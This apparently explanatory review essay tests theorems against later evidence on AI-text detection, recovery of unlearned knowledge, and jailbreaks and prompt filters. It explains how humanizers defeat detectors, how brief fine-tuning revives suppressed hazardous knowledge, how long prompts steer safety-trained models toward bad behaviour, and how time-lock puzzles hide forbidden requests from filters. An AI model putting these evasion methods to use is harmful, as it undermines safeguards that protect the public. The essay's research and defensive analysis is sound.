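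A watermark that survived every rewriting would be a disadvantage for some uses. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) want to stop people from framing a provider by planting its watermark on harmful text that its model never generated. They therefore require the detector to flag a text if and only if it is close to something the model produced, and they construct a scheme that achieves this for edits that replace symbols. Under their definition, a text rewritten so heavily that it is no longer close to the model's output should count as unmarked.

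## Has AI-written text become undetectable, as an early theorem suggested?

Much AI-written text has no watermark, or had one that paraphrasing removed. Teachers and editors can use a detector to recognise such text. A detector is a program that looks for statistical differences between human and machine writing. In March 2023 a theorem seemed to show that detectors would stop working as language models improved. More than three years later, the best detectors still recognise nearly everything that leading models write in response to ordinary requests. They do much worse when someone has tried to disguise the text.

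### The bound

A detector gives each text a score, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be AI-written. The usual measure of a detector's quality is AUROC, the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources of text are. A yes-or-no test may answer "yes" for a larger share of AI texts than human texts, or the reverse, and TV is the largest such difference across all possible tests. It is 0 if both sources produce any given text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

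Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for every detector

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof starts from the definition of TV, which implies that a detector that flags a share x of human texts can flag at most a share x + TV of AI texts, up to 100%. AUROC is the average share of AI texts flagged as x runs from 0 to 1, so averaging this limit over x gives the formula.

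If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so the best possible detector would rank an AI text above a human one at most 68% of the time. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. For a school to catch 90% of AI essays while accusing 1% of honest students, the TV must be at least 0.89.

The bound holds for detectors with unlimited computing power, but it doesn't specify how far apart human and AI writing are. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore assumed that as models that imitate human text become more advanced, their output will come closer to it. They supported this with two experiments. In one, small neural networks learned artificial sequences of three tokens. In the other, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with text from the web, after sorting the vocabulary into just five groups.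 Larger models came closer to the original text in both experiments, but this is slim evidence about modern chatbots.

Sadasivan and colleagues themselves call the theorem "not a surprising result". Three years earlier, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, had shown that the better a model predicts human text, the harder its own output is to detect. Their formula also contains the main objection to pessimism. For independent tokens and a fixed rate of false accusations, the chance of missing a long AI text of n tokens falls roughly as

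exp(−nD)

where D measures how much worse the model predicts human text than a perfect model would. If D were 0.01, doubling the text from 500 to 1,000 tokens would cut the miss rate from about 0.7% to 0.005%.

### How small differences add up

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) made this objection to the new theorem a month after it appeared. Suppose some feature appears in 45% of human sentences and 55% of AI sentences, which otherwise don't differ. The TV for a single sentence is then 0.1, so no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595.

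Now suppose the detector sees 1,000 independent sentences from the same source and flags the source if more than half have the feature. A human source would average about 450 sentences with the feature, with a standard deviation of 16, and would exceed 500 less than once in 1,000 tries. The detector would miss an AI source about as rarely. With only 100 sentences, it would be wrong about one time in six.

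Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number. If the TV per sentence fell to 0.01, the detector in this example would need about 100,000 sentences, as many as in a dozen novels. Detection would still be possible in principle, but a student's essay would be too short.

The words and sentences of a real text are not independent samples. A writer who likes semicolons uses them throughout, so the tenth semicolon adds little evidence beyond the first. In the extreme case, every text would have the feature in all of its sentences or in none. Sentences after the first would then add no evidence, and the AUROC bound would stay at 0.595 however long the text was. Real writing falls between this case and full independence.

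Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to texts made up of independent groups of related sentences, such as passages on different topics. Reliable detection takes more text when the sentences within a group depend on each other, but it is still possible with enough text. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024), Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai proved, without such simplifying assumptions, that the average improbability of the words in a long text written by a model must settle near a value determined by the model's own probabilities. If a long text's average is far from this value, the model almost certainly didn't write it. The result doesn't guarantee that the average for human writing will be far from this value.

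The reply is consistent with the original bound, which applies equally to sentences, essays and whole collections of posts. The TV between human and AI essays is larger than the TV between single sentences. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the AUROC of several existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as they were given more text. Paraphrasing lowered the scores by about 15%, but longer passages still improved detection.

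### Ordinary text from recent models

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and on matching passages by each of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the same detectors on 495 human passages and on text by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) studied abstracts of research papers and versions of them by Gemini 3 Flash.

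The table shows their results. For Jabarian and Imas, the first two columns of figures use a score threshold of 0.5 and give the range across models for AI text. For Karr and colleagues, the human texts are abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and the undisguised AI texts are abstracts the model wrote from the body of a paper.

| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | Disguised AI texts missed |
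|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% | 1–3% | few |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% | about half |
| Jabarian and Imas | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | about 5–21% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 3% | over 96% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 0% | 15–16% | over 96% |

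In a smaller check, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 400 texts, 200 by humans and 200 by recent frontier models.

These results make it possible to use the theorem in reverse. Jabarian and Imas calculated Pangram's AUROC separately for each model and type of text, and the lowest value was 0.998, for restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Rearranging the bound gives

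TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

which is about 0.94. Allowing for sampling error, human and AI reviews were therefore very far apart, even though they averaged only about 130 words. The theorem rules out reliable detection when the TV is small, and for these texts it was close to its maximum.

Jabarian and Imas also tested an older open-source detector, trained to recognise GPT-2. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 95% of human passages as AI-written. Text from newer models differed from GPT-2's, but detectors trained on newer text could still recognise it. Anyone who tested only the older detector might have concluded that AI-written text had become indistinguishable from human writing.

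Even a low error rate can harm many people. Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6% is consistent with that result. At that rate, a publisher who screened 10,000 human manuscripts would wrongly suspect about 60 authors. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter whose sample was rejected after several detectors flagged it, although she says she wrote it all herself.

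Detectors also agree less often on published text than their test scores would suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 1,000 newspaper articles. GPTZero classified 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI as human-written. Nobody can tell which detector was right without knowing how the journalists worked.

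Some of these articles may have had both human and machine authors, which the theorem doesn't cover because it assumes each text comes from one of two sources. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of existing abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Whether these flags count as errors depends on whether a school or journal allows such help. Many detectors have a "mixed" label for doubtful cases. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false-positive rate rises about tenfold if one counts both mixed and low-confidence labels as evidence of AI.

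### Disguised text

A user can disguise AI text by asking for a particular person's style. Epoch AI gave each model five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in that style. The detectors had missed at most 1% of texts written from a plain prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% of the imitations. Scientific writing was hardest, with miss rates of 24% to 29%. Pangram missed 16 of 33 scientific imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures count a "mixed" verdict as a miss, and a more lenient count would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6%.

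Sadasivan and colleagues had anticipated this method, noting that their bound also applies to the writing of one person or group, and to a model that an adversary has trained to copy it. Epoch AI's test needed only a prompt, but it doesn't show that the imitations were statistically close to the originals. A detector's false-positive and miss rates must add up to at least 1 − TV, so Pangram's 0% and 10% imply a TV of about 0.9 or more.

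Commercial "humanizers", which rewrite AI text to evade detectors, can be far more effective. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that one of them, StealthGPT, made GPTZero miss about half of AI texts but had little effect on Pangram. But when Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, in 2026, both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI abstracts. They didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning, though, and a garbled paper is of little use to an attacker.

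The 96% miss rate doesn't show that the TV is small, so it doesn't confirm the theorem. A better detector might catch the texts that this one missed. Humanizing the abstracts left measurable traces. The share of long words fell from 18% to 14%, and the vocabulary became less varied, though part of that change in vocabulary may be due to the texts' greater length. A detector trained on this humanizer's output might recognise it, at least until the humanizer is updated.

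### Why better models have not converged with human writing

The theorem predicts poor detection only if the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text becomes small, but many readers took it as a more general forecast. The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* presents it under the heading "Impossibility Result". The general forecast seems natural if better language models write more like people.

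In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict human text, which reduces the D in Varshney and colleagues' formula. But developers then train chatbots to give answers that people rate as helpful, which rewards a clear and agreeable style rather than the full variety of human writing. The settings used to run a model can further widen the gap between its text and human text. Jabarian and Imas, for example, used a common setting that makes a model choose its more likely words even more often than its probabilities imply. Chakraborty and colleagues add that human writers are so diverse that matching all of them exactly would be very difficult.

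None of this proves that the gap must remain. A developer could train a model specifically to imitate people, and trying to detect its text would test the theorem better than trying to detect text from a chatbot trained to be helpful. Epoch AI's results on scientific writing suggest that such a model might be hard to catch in short texts.

On current evidence, ordinary chatbot output is still detectable, contrary to the forecast that readers drew from the theorem. The forecast gave no date or level of capability at which detection should fail, so no result could show that it was overdue. It was partly right about deliberate imitation, which does make detection harder. Evasion by paraphrase was hardly a prediction, because Sadasivan and colleagues demonstrated it in the same paper. Their paraphraser cut the AUROC of DetectGPT, a detector that needs no training, from 0.965 to 0.598. Anyone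 who expected every detector to fail against a determined attacker would have foreseen the success of humanizers without any mathematics. The theorem differed from this general pessimism in suggesting that detectors would also fail on text that nobody had tried to disguise, which has not happened so far.

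## Did theory foresee that unlearned knowledge can be recovered?

Unlearning is any procedure that tries to remove the influence of particular data, or a particular piece of knowledge, from a model after training. A developer may use it because someone has demanded that the company delete their records, as European privacy law allows, or because the model contains information that could help someone make a weapon. Early in 2024, researchers showed that a little further training can bring unlearned knowledge back, and the theorems that explain this came later. Theorists had published a warning in 2021, but it was about whether a company can prove that it deleted someone's data.

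### Three goals

Suppose a publisher asks a company to make its model forget a novel. The company might try to match retraining, by producing a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the novel. It might aim only for suppression, so that the model doesn't reveal the plot when users ask, or for removal, so that nobody can get the plot back out of the model, even by training it further. A model retrained without the novel may still reveal the plot if its training data included reviews that describe it, and a model that suppresses the plot may still store it.

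In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which achieving one of these goals did not achieve the other. They trained an image classifier on data that included poisoned images, which taught it to give a wrong answer whenever a picture contained a hidden trigger. The defender knew about only 10% of the poisoned images. After retraining without those, the trigger still worked 76% to 100% of the time, because the other poisoned images remained in the data. Editing a single layer of the network cut that rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but one to ten steps of further training brought the behaviour back.

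### Can a company prove that it deleted the data?

The 2021 warning, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021), showed how a company could fake evidence that it had retrained a model without a deleted example. At each step of training a neural network, the training program works out how each example in a small batch would change the weights, then applies the average change. Two different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest company can therefore edit its training log, replacing every batch that contained the deleted example with one that doesn't contain it but would have led to nearly the same weights. The altered log makes it look as if the existing, unchanged model was trained without the example.

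Larger batches make this easier, because averages over many examples vary less. If the changes that single examples cause have a total variance of σ², the average over b examples is at least δ away from its expected value with a probability of at most

σ² / (bδ²)

With σ² = 1 and δ = 0.1, this is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 1% for a batch of 10,000. Two batches each within δ of the expected value are within 2δ of each other. An auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. A forger with large enough batches can stay within any such tolerance.

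The proof assumes the company can choose its batch size and collect as much extra data as it likes, which is unrealistic once a model is finished. But in a test with a small network trained on MNIST digits, Thudi and colleagues replaced batches of 1,000 images and came within about 0.000001 of the original weights at each step they forged. They conclude that an auditor must check the deletion procedure, because neither the final weights nor a training log proves deletion. Their argument doesn't imply that anyone could recover the data from an honestly retrained model.

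Even retraining a model without a deleted record can reveal that record. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) shows that this can happen when people's deletion requests depend on the model. Suppose Ann asks a company to delete her record, which is either 0 or 1. Bob asks it to delete his record too, but only if he can tell from the model's behaviour that Ann's is 1. Anyone who notices that Bob's data are missing from the retrained model then knows Ann's value. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a simpler leak. Their deletions matched retraining exactly, but an attacker with the models from before and after deletion could tell deleted records from others with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.98.

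### Why shortcuts miss the retrained model

Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so developers look for shortcuts. The most common is gradient ascent, which changes the model's weights to increase its error on the data to be forgotten (the forget set), whereas ordinary training changes them to reduce the error on an example.

This aims at the wrong target, because a retrained model wouldn't do especially badly on the forget set. Suppose a company deletes 1,000 photographs chosen at random. To a model that never saw them, they are like any other new photographs, so its accuracy on them should be close to its accuracy on a test set. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, proved that

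Pr[the two accuracies differ by ε or more] ≤ 2 × exp(−2mε²)

where m is the number of deleted examples. For 1,000 photographs, the chance of a difference of five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. A method that drives accuracy on them towards zero therefore moves away from the retrained model. In a simplified case with correlated data, the method's solution and the retrained model even lie on opposite sides of the original model, so the company would do better to leave the model alone.

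Many methods also train on the remaining data to limit the damage. They minimize the error on the remaining data minus ρ times the error on the forget set, whereas retraining corresponds to ρ = 0. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, calculated the resulting mismatch exactly for linear regression. With a single deleted example, on which the retrained model's error would be e, the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models on that example differ by

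e × ρk / (1 − ρk)

Here k measures how unusual the example is compared with the remaining data. If ρk = 0.5, the unlearned model's error is twice the retrained model's. If the remaining data include many similar examples, k is small and so is the mismatch.

The order of training is another obstacle to unlearning. Developers train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on safety data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares two linear models that learned from the same two datasets in opposite orders and so ended up with slightly different weights. The unlearning method uses only the forget set and has no information about the order.

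A model with one weight illustrates the proof. Suppose the forget set is a single example with input 1, the loss is the squared error, and the step size is 0.05. Each step of gradient ascent then multiplies the difference between the two models by 1.1. If they start 0.01 apart, they are 1.17 apart after 50 steps, and they cannot both be close to the same retrained model. For models with many weights, the theorem states that after enough steps

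average squared difference in predictions ≥ C × (1 + g)²ᵗ

where t is the number of steps, and C and g are positive constants that depend on the data and the step size.

However, this calculation magnifies any difference between two models, whatever its cause. Gradient ascent on a linear model never converges, and in practice people stop it early. The theorem is therefore mostly about the instability of gradient ascent, and it doesn't cover methods that also use the remaining data or that prepare for deletion during training. Yu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that the order of training matters. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets, varying whether the safety data came first, second, third or last, and then made each model unlearn the safety data. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the log probability of refusals by 14.9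 when the safety data had come first, but by only 2.9 when they had come last.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies unlearning methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. These methods can fail because their inputs may lack the information they need. For example, suppose a lender's model approves everyone who earns at least as much as the poorest past borrower who repaid. In one dataset, the two poorest such borrowers earn $20,000 and $21,000. In another, they earn $20,000 and $35,000. Both datasets produce a model with a threshold of $20,000. If the poorest borrower asks for deletion, retraining would raise the threshold to $21,000 in the first case and $35,000 in the second. The model and the deleted record are the same in both cases, so a method that has only these cannot determine which new threshold is right.

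Radić and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for any learning algorithm that has such pairs of datasets. They also calculate how much information a model would have to store to avoid the problem. A threshold learner trained on n of N possible values normally retains about log(N/n) bits of information about its data. To handle up to m deletions, it needs on the order of m times as much. With 1,000 examples from a million possible values, that is about 10 bits without deletions and on the order of 1,000 bits for 100 deletions. A model could pass the test by storing its whole training set, but that would do little to reassure someone who wants their data deleted.

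All these theorems concern whether an unlearned model matches one retrained without the data to be forgotten. A model can fail to match by forgetting too much as well as too little, so the theorems don't predict that anyone will recover the knowledge.

### How suppressed knowledge comes back

The first warnings about recovery came from experiments. Late in 2023, Jain and colleagues argued that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, and that further training quickly restores the hidden abilities. Lynch and colleagues tested unlearned language models in February 2024. Łucki and colleagues published more attacks that autumn, as did Deeb and Roger. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across this literature, attackers could consistently undo existing protections with at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

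Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can behave almost exactly like one retrained without the unwanted data and still hold much of the unwanted knowledge in its weights. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When both models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

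More than a year later, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, gave a theoretical account of how this can happen. The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers, the hidden state, into a score for every token. The model's probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores. If moving the hidden state in some direction adds the same amount to every score, the output doesn't change, and information stored along that direction is invisible from outside. Reisizadeh and colleagues proved two bounds:

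information about the secret in the output ≤ ε² × V

information about the secret in the hidden state ≥ ½ log₂(1 + P/τ²) bits

V and P both measure how widely the hidden state varies with the secret along the direction. ε measures how unevenly a move in that direction changes the scores, and τ² is the variance of random noise. If ε is 0 and P is three times τ², the output reveals nothing about the secret, while the hidden state contains at least one bit of information about it. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent of the secret.

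The theorem shows that information can be hidden in this way, but doesn't establish that any real method does so. The second bound is also uninformative for many realistic secrets. If the secret has a limited number of possible values, as a year or a name does, P is zero and the bound guarantees only that the information is at least zero. The paper's experiments are more persuasive. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained small decoders to read answers from the hidden states of unlearned models. In one case, a model that had unlearned a set of news articles gave the year of a party as 2004, but the decoder recovered the correct year, 2005, from an intermediate layer. After 75 steps of further training on a small part of the forget set, the models produced by all the earlier unlearning methods they tested had regained much of the lost knowledge.

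Bhattacharjee and colleagues have a simpler proof that tests of a model's outputs can't establish that knowledge was removed. Any model that passes such a test can be given a copy of the original model's internal features, connected to the output with weights of zero. The new model gives exactly the same answers, so it also passes, yet it contains all the original's knowledge. The proof covers every possible output test, but again it doesn't show how often real methods leave knowledge behind.

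Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a different explanation, based on data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, since likely text needs fewer bits. They treat a language model as a program that compresses all its training data together, so that a large dataset influences it more than a small one. Suppose the large dataset is general text and the small one is safety training, and someone adds a little new data. Ji and colleagues proved that the model then gets worse at compressing both, and that

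(rate of loss on the small dataset) ≈ constant × (D₁/D₂) × (rate of loss on the large dataset)

where D₁ and D₂ are the sizes of the large and small datasets. If there is 10,000 times as much general text as safety data, new training wears away the safety training on the order of 10,000 times faster.

The proof assumes that the model learns from all the datasets at once. In practice, developers train on them one after another, which can give the latest data more influence than its size suggests. The proof also assumes that the texts in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the proof's main limitation. Finally, the proof is about fine-tuning that adds new data, so it doesn't directly cover gradient ascent.

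The experiments only partly fit the theorem. Models trained on more safe examples lost their safe behaviour faster when later trained on unsafe ones. The theorem seems to predict the opposite, because more safety data makes the ratio D₁/D₂ smaller.

### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Knowledge can also come back without any change to the weights. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, give the example of a model that has learned that a tiger is a big, striped cat. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model keeps the concepts of cats, size and stripes, because it needs them for other purposes, such as recognizing zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat in the prompt, give it any name, and ask the model to reason about it. This would work even on a model that had never learned about tigers, so no unlearning method could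 prevent it. The paper concludes that developers will also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

This is an informal argument, not a theorem, and it assumes that the pieces remain in the model and that the model can combine them. O'Brien and colleagues tested the basic idea 13 months later, in August 2025, on models trained without most texts on certain hazardous biology topics. The models answered questions on these topics well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

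This result confirms the forecast, but the test was easy. A user who already has the passage gains little from the model. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about users with access to a search engine. A harder test would supply only harmless pieces and check whether the model could work out the rest.

### Forecasts and explanations

The table compares the date of each main argument with the evidence available at the time.

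| Argument | Date | What it limits | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thudi and colleagues | October 2021 | Proof of deletion from weights or training logs | Demonstrated in the same paper |
| Ji and colleagues | June 2024 | How long fine-tuned behaviour lasts | Fine-tuning had already undone safety training |
| Shumailov and colleagues | July 2024 | Control of content by unlearning alone | Models could already learn from prompts; direct test 13 months later |
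| Yu and colleagues | October 2025 | Matching retraining by gradient ascent | Gradient ascent was already known to be unreliable |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | September 2026 | Evidence of removal from outputs | Recovery experiments since early 2024 |
| Radić and colleagues | October 2026 | Matching retraining from the model and forget set alone | Similar methods had already failed |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | December 2026 | Evidence of removal from outputs | Recovery experiments since early 2024 |

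Only Shumailov and colleagues' argument clearly preceded a direct test of its prediction. Ji and colleagues' theorem came out a few months before the attacks of autumn 2024, but after those of February, and it wasn't about unlearning. Jain and colleagues' experiments were an earlier and more specific warning that further training would revive suppressed knowledge.

### Ways around the arguments

An attacker can't recover knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien and colleagues used automatic filters to remove documents related to hazardous biology from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Scores on unrelated subjects did not drop, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

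The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times more than models with protections added after training. Those added protections could fail even when the further training had nothing to do with biology. But filtering has to happen before training, so it doesn't help with an existing model. It also doesn't stop a user from supplying the information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues blocked such prompts by combining filtering with a method that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the relevant text.

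For existing models, Lee and colleagues propose suppressing the unwanted knowledge and then using distillation, which trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. In the Korean experiment, a new network that copied the English-only model relearned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Hidden knowledge makes output tests unreliable, but the fact that it is hidden helps the defender here, because a network that learns only from outputs has little opportunity to pick up knowledge that doesn't show in them.

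Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and then repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

α controls how much of the old model survives, and β sets the strength of the noise. A higher α makes relearning slower but the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, on small models, the method was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google had already trained. Relearning hazardous knowledge became slower, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5%, and other methods offered a similar compromise.

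Simpler models can be designed to allow exact deletion. Someone who stores the sum of 100 people's heights can remove one person from the average by subtracting one number, without measuring anyone again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues build classifiers that depend on their training data mainly through such sums, and their method rechecks the few decisions that a deletion could change. For all 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched full retraining up to rounding error.

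The method sacrifices accuracy or coverage. With features designed by hand, the classifier labeled only 49% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With features from a large pretrained network it reached 98%, but the guarantee doesn't cover the images used to train that network. The method also has to store extra information, much as Radić and colleagues' theorem would suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that any exact method for the central fitting step must store on the order of d² numbers for d features, or about a million for the 1,024 features they used.

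## Did theory foresee that prompt filters and safety training can be circumvented?

Developers who can't remove dangerous knowledge from a chatbot can train it to refuse requests for that knowledge. They can also add a filter that blocks or rewords suspicious prompts before the model reads them. A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats these protections. Theory didn't foresee jailbreaks, because users were already sharing them for ChatGPT when the first of three theorems about them appeared in April 2023. But according to the theorems, certain protections will keep failing however much their designers improve them.

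### Rare behaviour and long prompts

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a mixture of two distributions over text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The badly behaved one accounts for a small share α of what the model would write without a prompt. Safety training reduces α but seldom brings it to zero.

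A prompt changes the odds between the two writers. After a sentence that is typical of the bad writer, the model is more likely to continue as that writer would. The theorem assumes that each such sentence multiplies the odds by at least about e^β on average. Behaviour has a score from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). Wolf and colleagues proved that some prompt can bring the model's average score to within ε of the bad writer's, and that the prompt needs no more than about this many sentences:

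(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

Suppose the bad writer's share is one in a billion and β is 5, so each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad writer by about 150. After five sentences, those odds are about 70 to 1. The formula gives 4.9 sentences for ε = 0.1. Making the bad writer a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences.

Common precautions also force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. Putting a safety instruction at the start of every conversation increases the prompt length the attacker needs in proportion to the length of the instruction. Generating 100 answers and picking the best-behaved one means the attacker needs about one more sentence when β is 5.

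The condition that α is above zero is easy to meet, because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. The other assumptions are harder to meet. The bad writer must behave badly after every possible prompt and must remain distinguishable from the good writer however long the text gets. Assuming that the model contains such a writer already assumes much of the conclusion.

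Nobody knows how to extract this writer from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 13B that they had trained to be disagreeable. They estimated that about three sentences in its style would change the behaviour of the ordinary chat model, and roughly that many did. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that harmful behaviour in general is organised this way.

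*Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) reported that one type of attack succeeded more often as the prompt got longer. This agrees with the theorem, which was about a year old, but does little to confirm it, because researchers had known since 2020 that models pick up patterns from their prompts and could already expect longer prompts to have more influence. The theorem's standard form also implies that bad behaviour stays rare at first and then takes over within a few sentences, whereas Anil and colleagues found a more gradual power law that continued over very long prompts. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues allow for other curves by letting β shrink as the prompt grows, but this flexibility means that a match with any one curve is weaker support for the theory.

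Two later papers, whose theorems make quite different assumptions, cite the same finding. *The Defense Trilemma* lists it as evidence that long prompts are harder to defend against. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) uses it to justify assuming that a model's internal processing doesn't cancel out an attacker's changes to the prompt. Because the finding fits all three theories, it can't show which of them is right.

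Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the same model before safety training. If this holds generally, which they leave as a conjecture, safety training makes unwanted behaviour rarer but easier to trigger. The conjecture would be a better test of the theory than prompt length, because fewer people would have guessed it.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

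A filter has to read every prompt, so developers usually make it much smaller than the model it guards. In July 2025, Ball and colleagues released a proof that, because of this difference in size, prompt filters cannot protect some models.

The proof relies on computational indistinguishability. Two sources of text are computationally indistinguishable if no test within a given limit on computing time answers "yes" noticeably more often for one than for the other. The total variation distance in the theorem about AI-text detectors accounts for every possible test, including tests that would take centuries to run. Two sources can therefore be far apart by that measure even if no filter limited to one second of computing can reliably tell them apart.

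The proof also assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the standard version in 1996. The maker multiplies two large primes to get n and picks a number r. The solver squares r, takes the remainder after dividing by n, squares that remainder, and so on for t squarings. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. With the primes 7 and 11 and r = 2, for example, they can work out that ten squarings give the same answer as two, which is 16. Other people apparently have to do the squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists, but decades of experience support the assumption.

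The theorem starts with any model M and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. If the puzzles are secure, there exist another model M′ and a source of adversarial prompts with the following properties:

- M′ almost always treats innocent prompts exactly as M does.
- The adversarial prompts make M′ respond as M would to a forbidden request.
- No filter that runs much faster than M′ can reliably tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

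The proof hides the forbidden request behind a puzzle that M′ has time to solve and the filter doesn't.

The phrase "there exist" is important because M′ is a wrapper that the proof builds around M specifically to find and solve hidden puzzles. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, who co-authored the theorem, states that the theorem does not make an arbitrary deployed model "already jailbreakable". But a regulator who required one low-compute filter for every company's models would have to worry that a company might supply M′, which amounts to a model with a hidden backdoor.

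The theorem covers "much faster" filters, meaning those that take fewer than about t^ε steps, where t is the number of steps needed to solve the puzzle and ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. If t is a million, the limit is about 1,000 steps when ε is 0.5 and about 250,000 when ε is 0.9. It is therefore unclear how much faster than a real model a real filter would have to be for the theorem to apply.

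Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) narrowed their claims in the version published at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They changed the title from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* to *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. In the new abstract, they specify that the result on prompt filters depends on unequal computing power. They also omit the original abstract's closing statement that an AI system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment", and the argument for it is now in an appendix. The paper's page on the conference website still has the old title and a broad abstract.

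Even the published conclusion, which calls for at least as many resources for safety as for capability, goes further than the theorem. The theorem doesn't show that an ordinary model needs that many, or that they would be enough for any model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further still and extends the result to any filter-based system and all future technologies.

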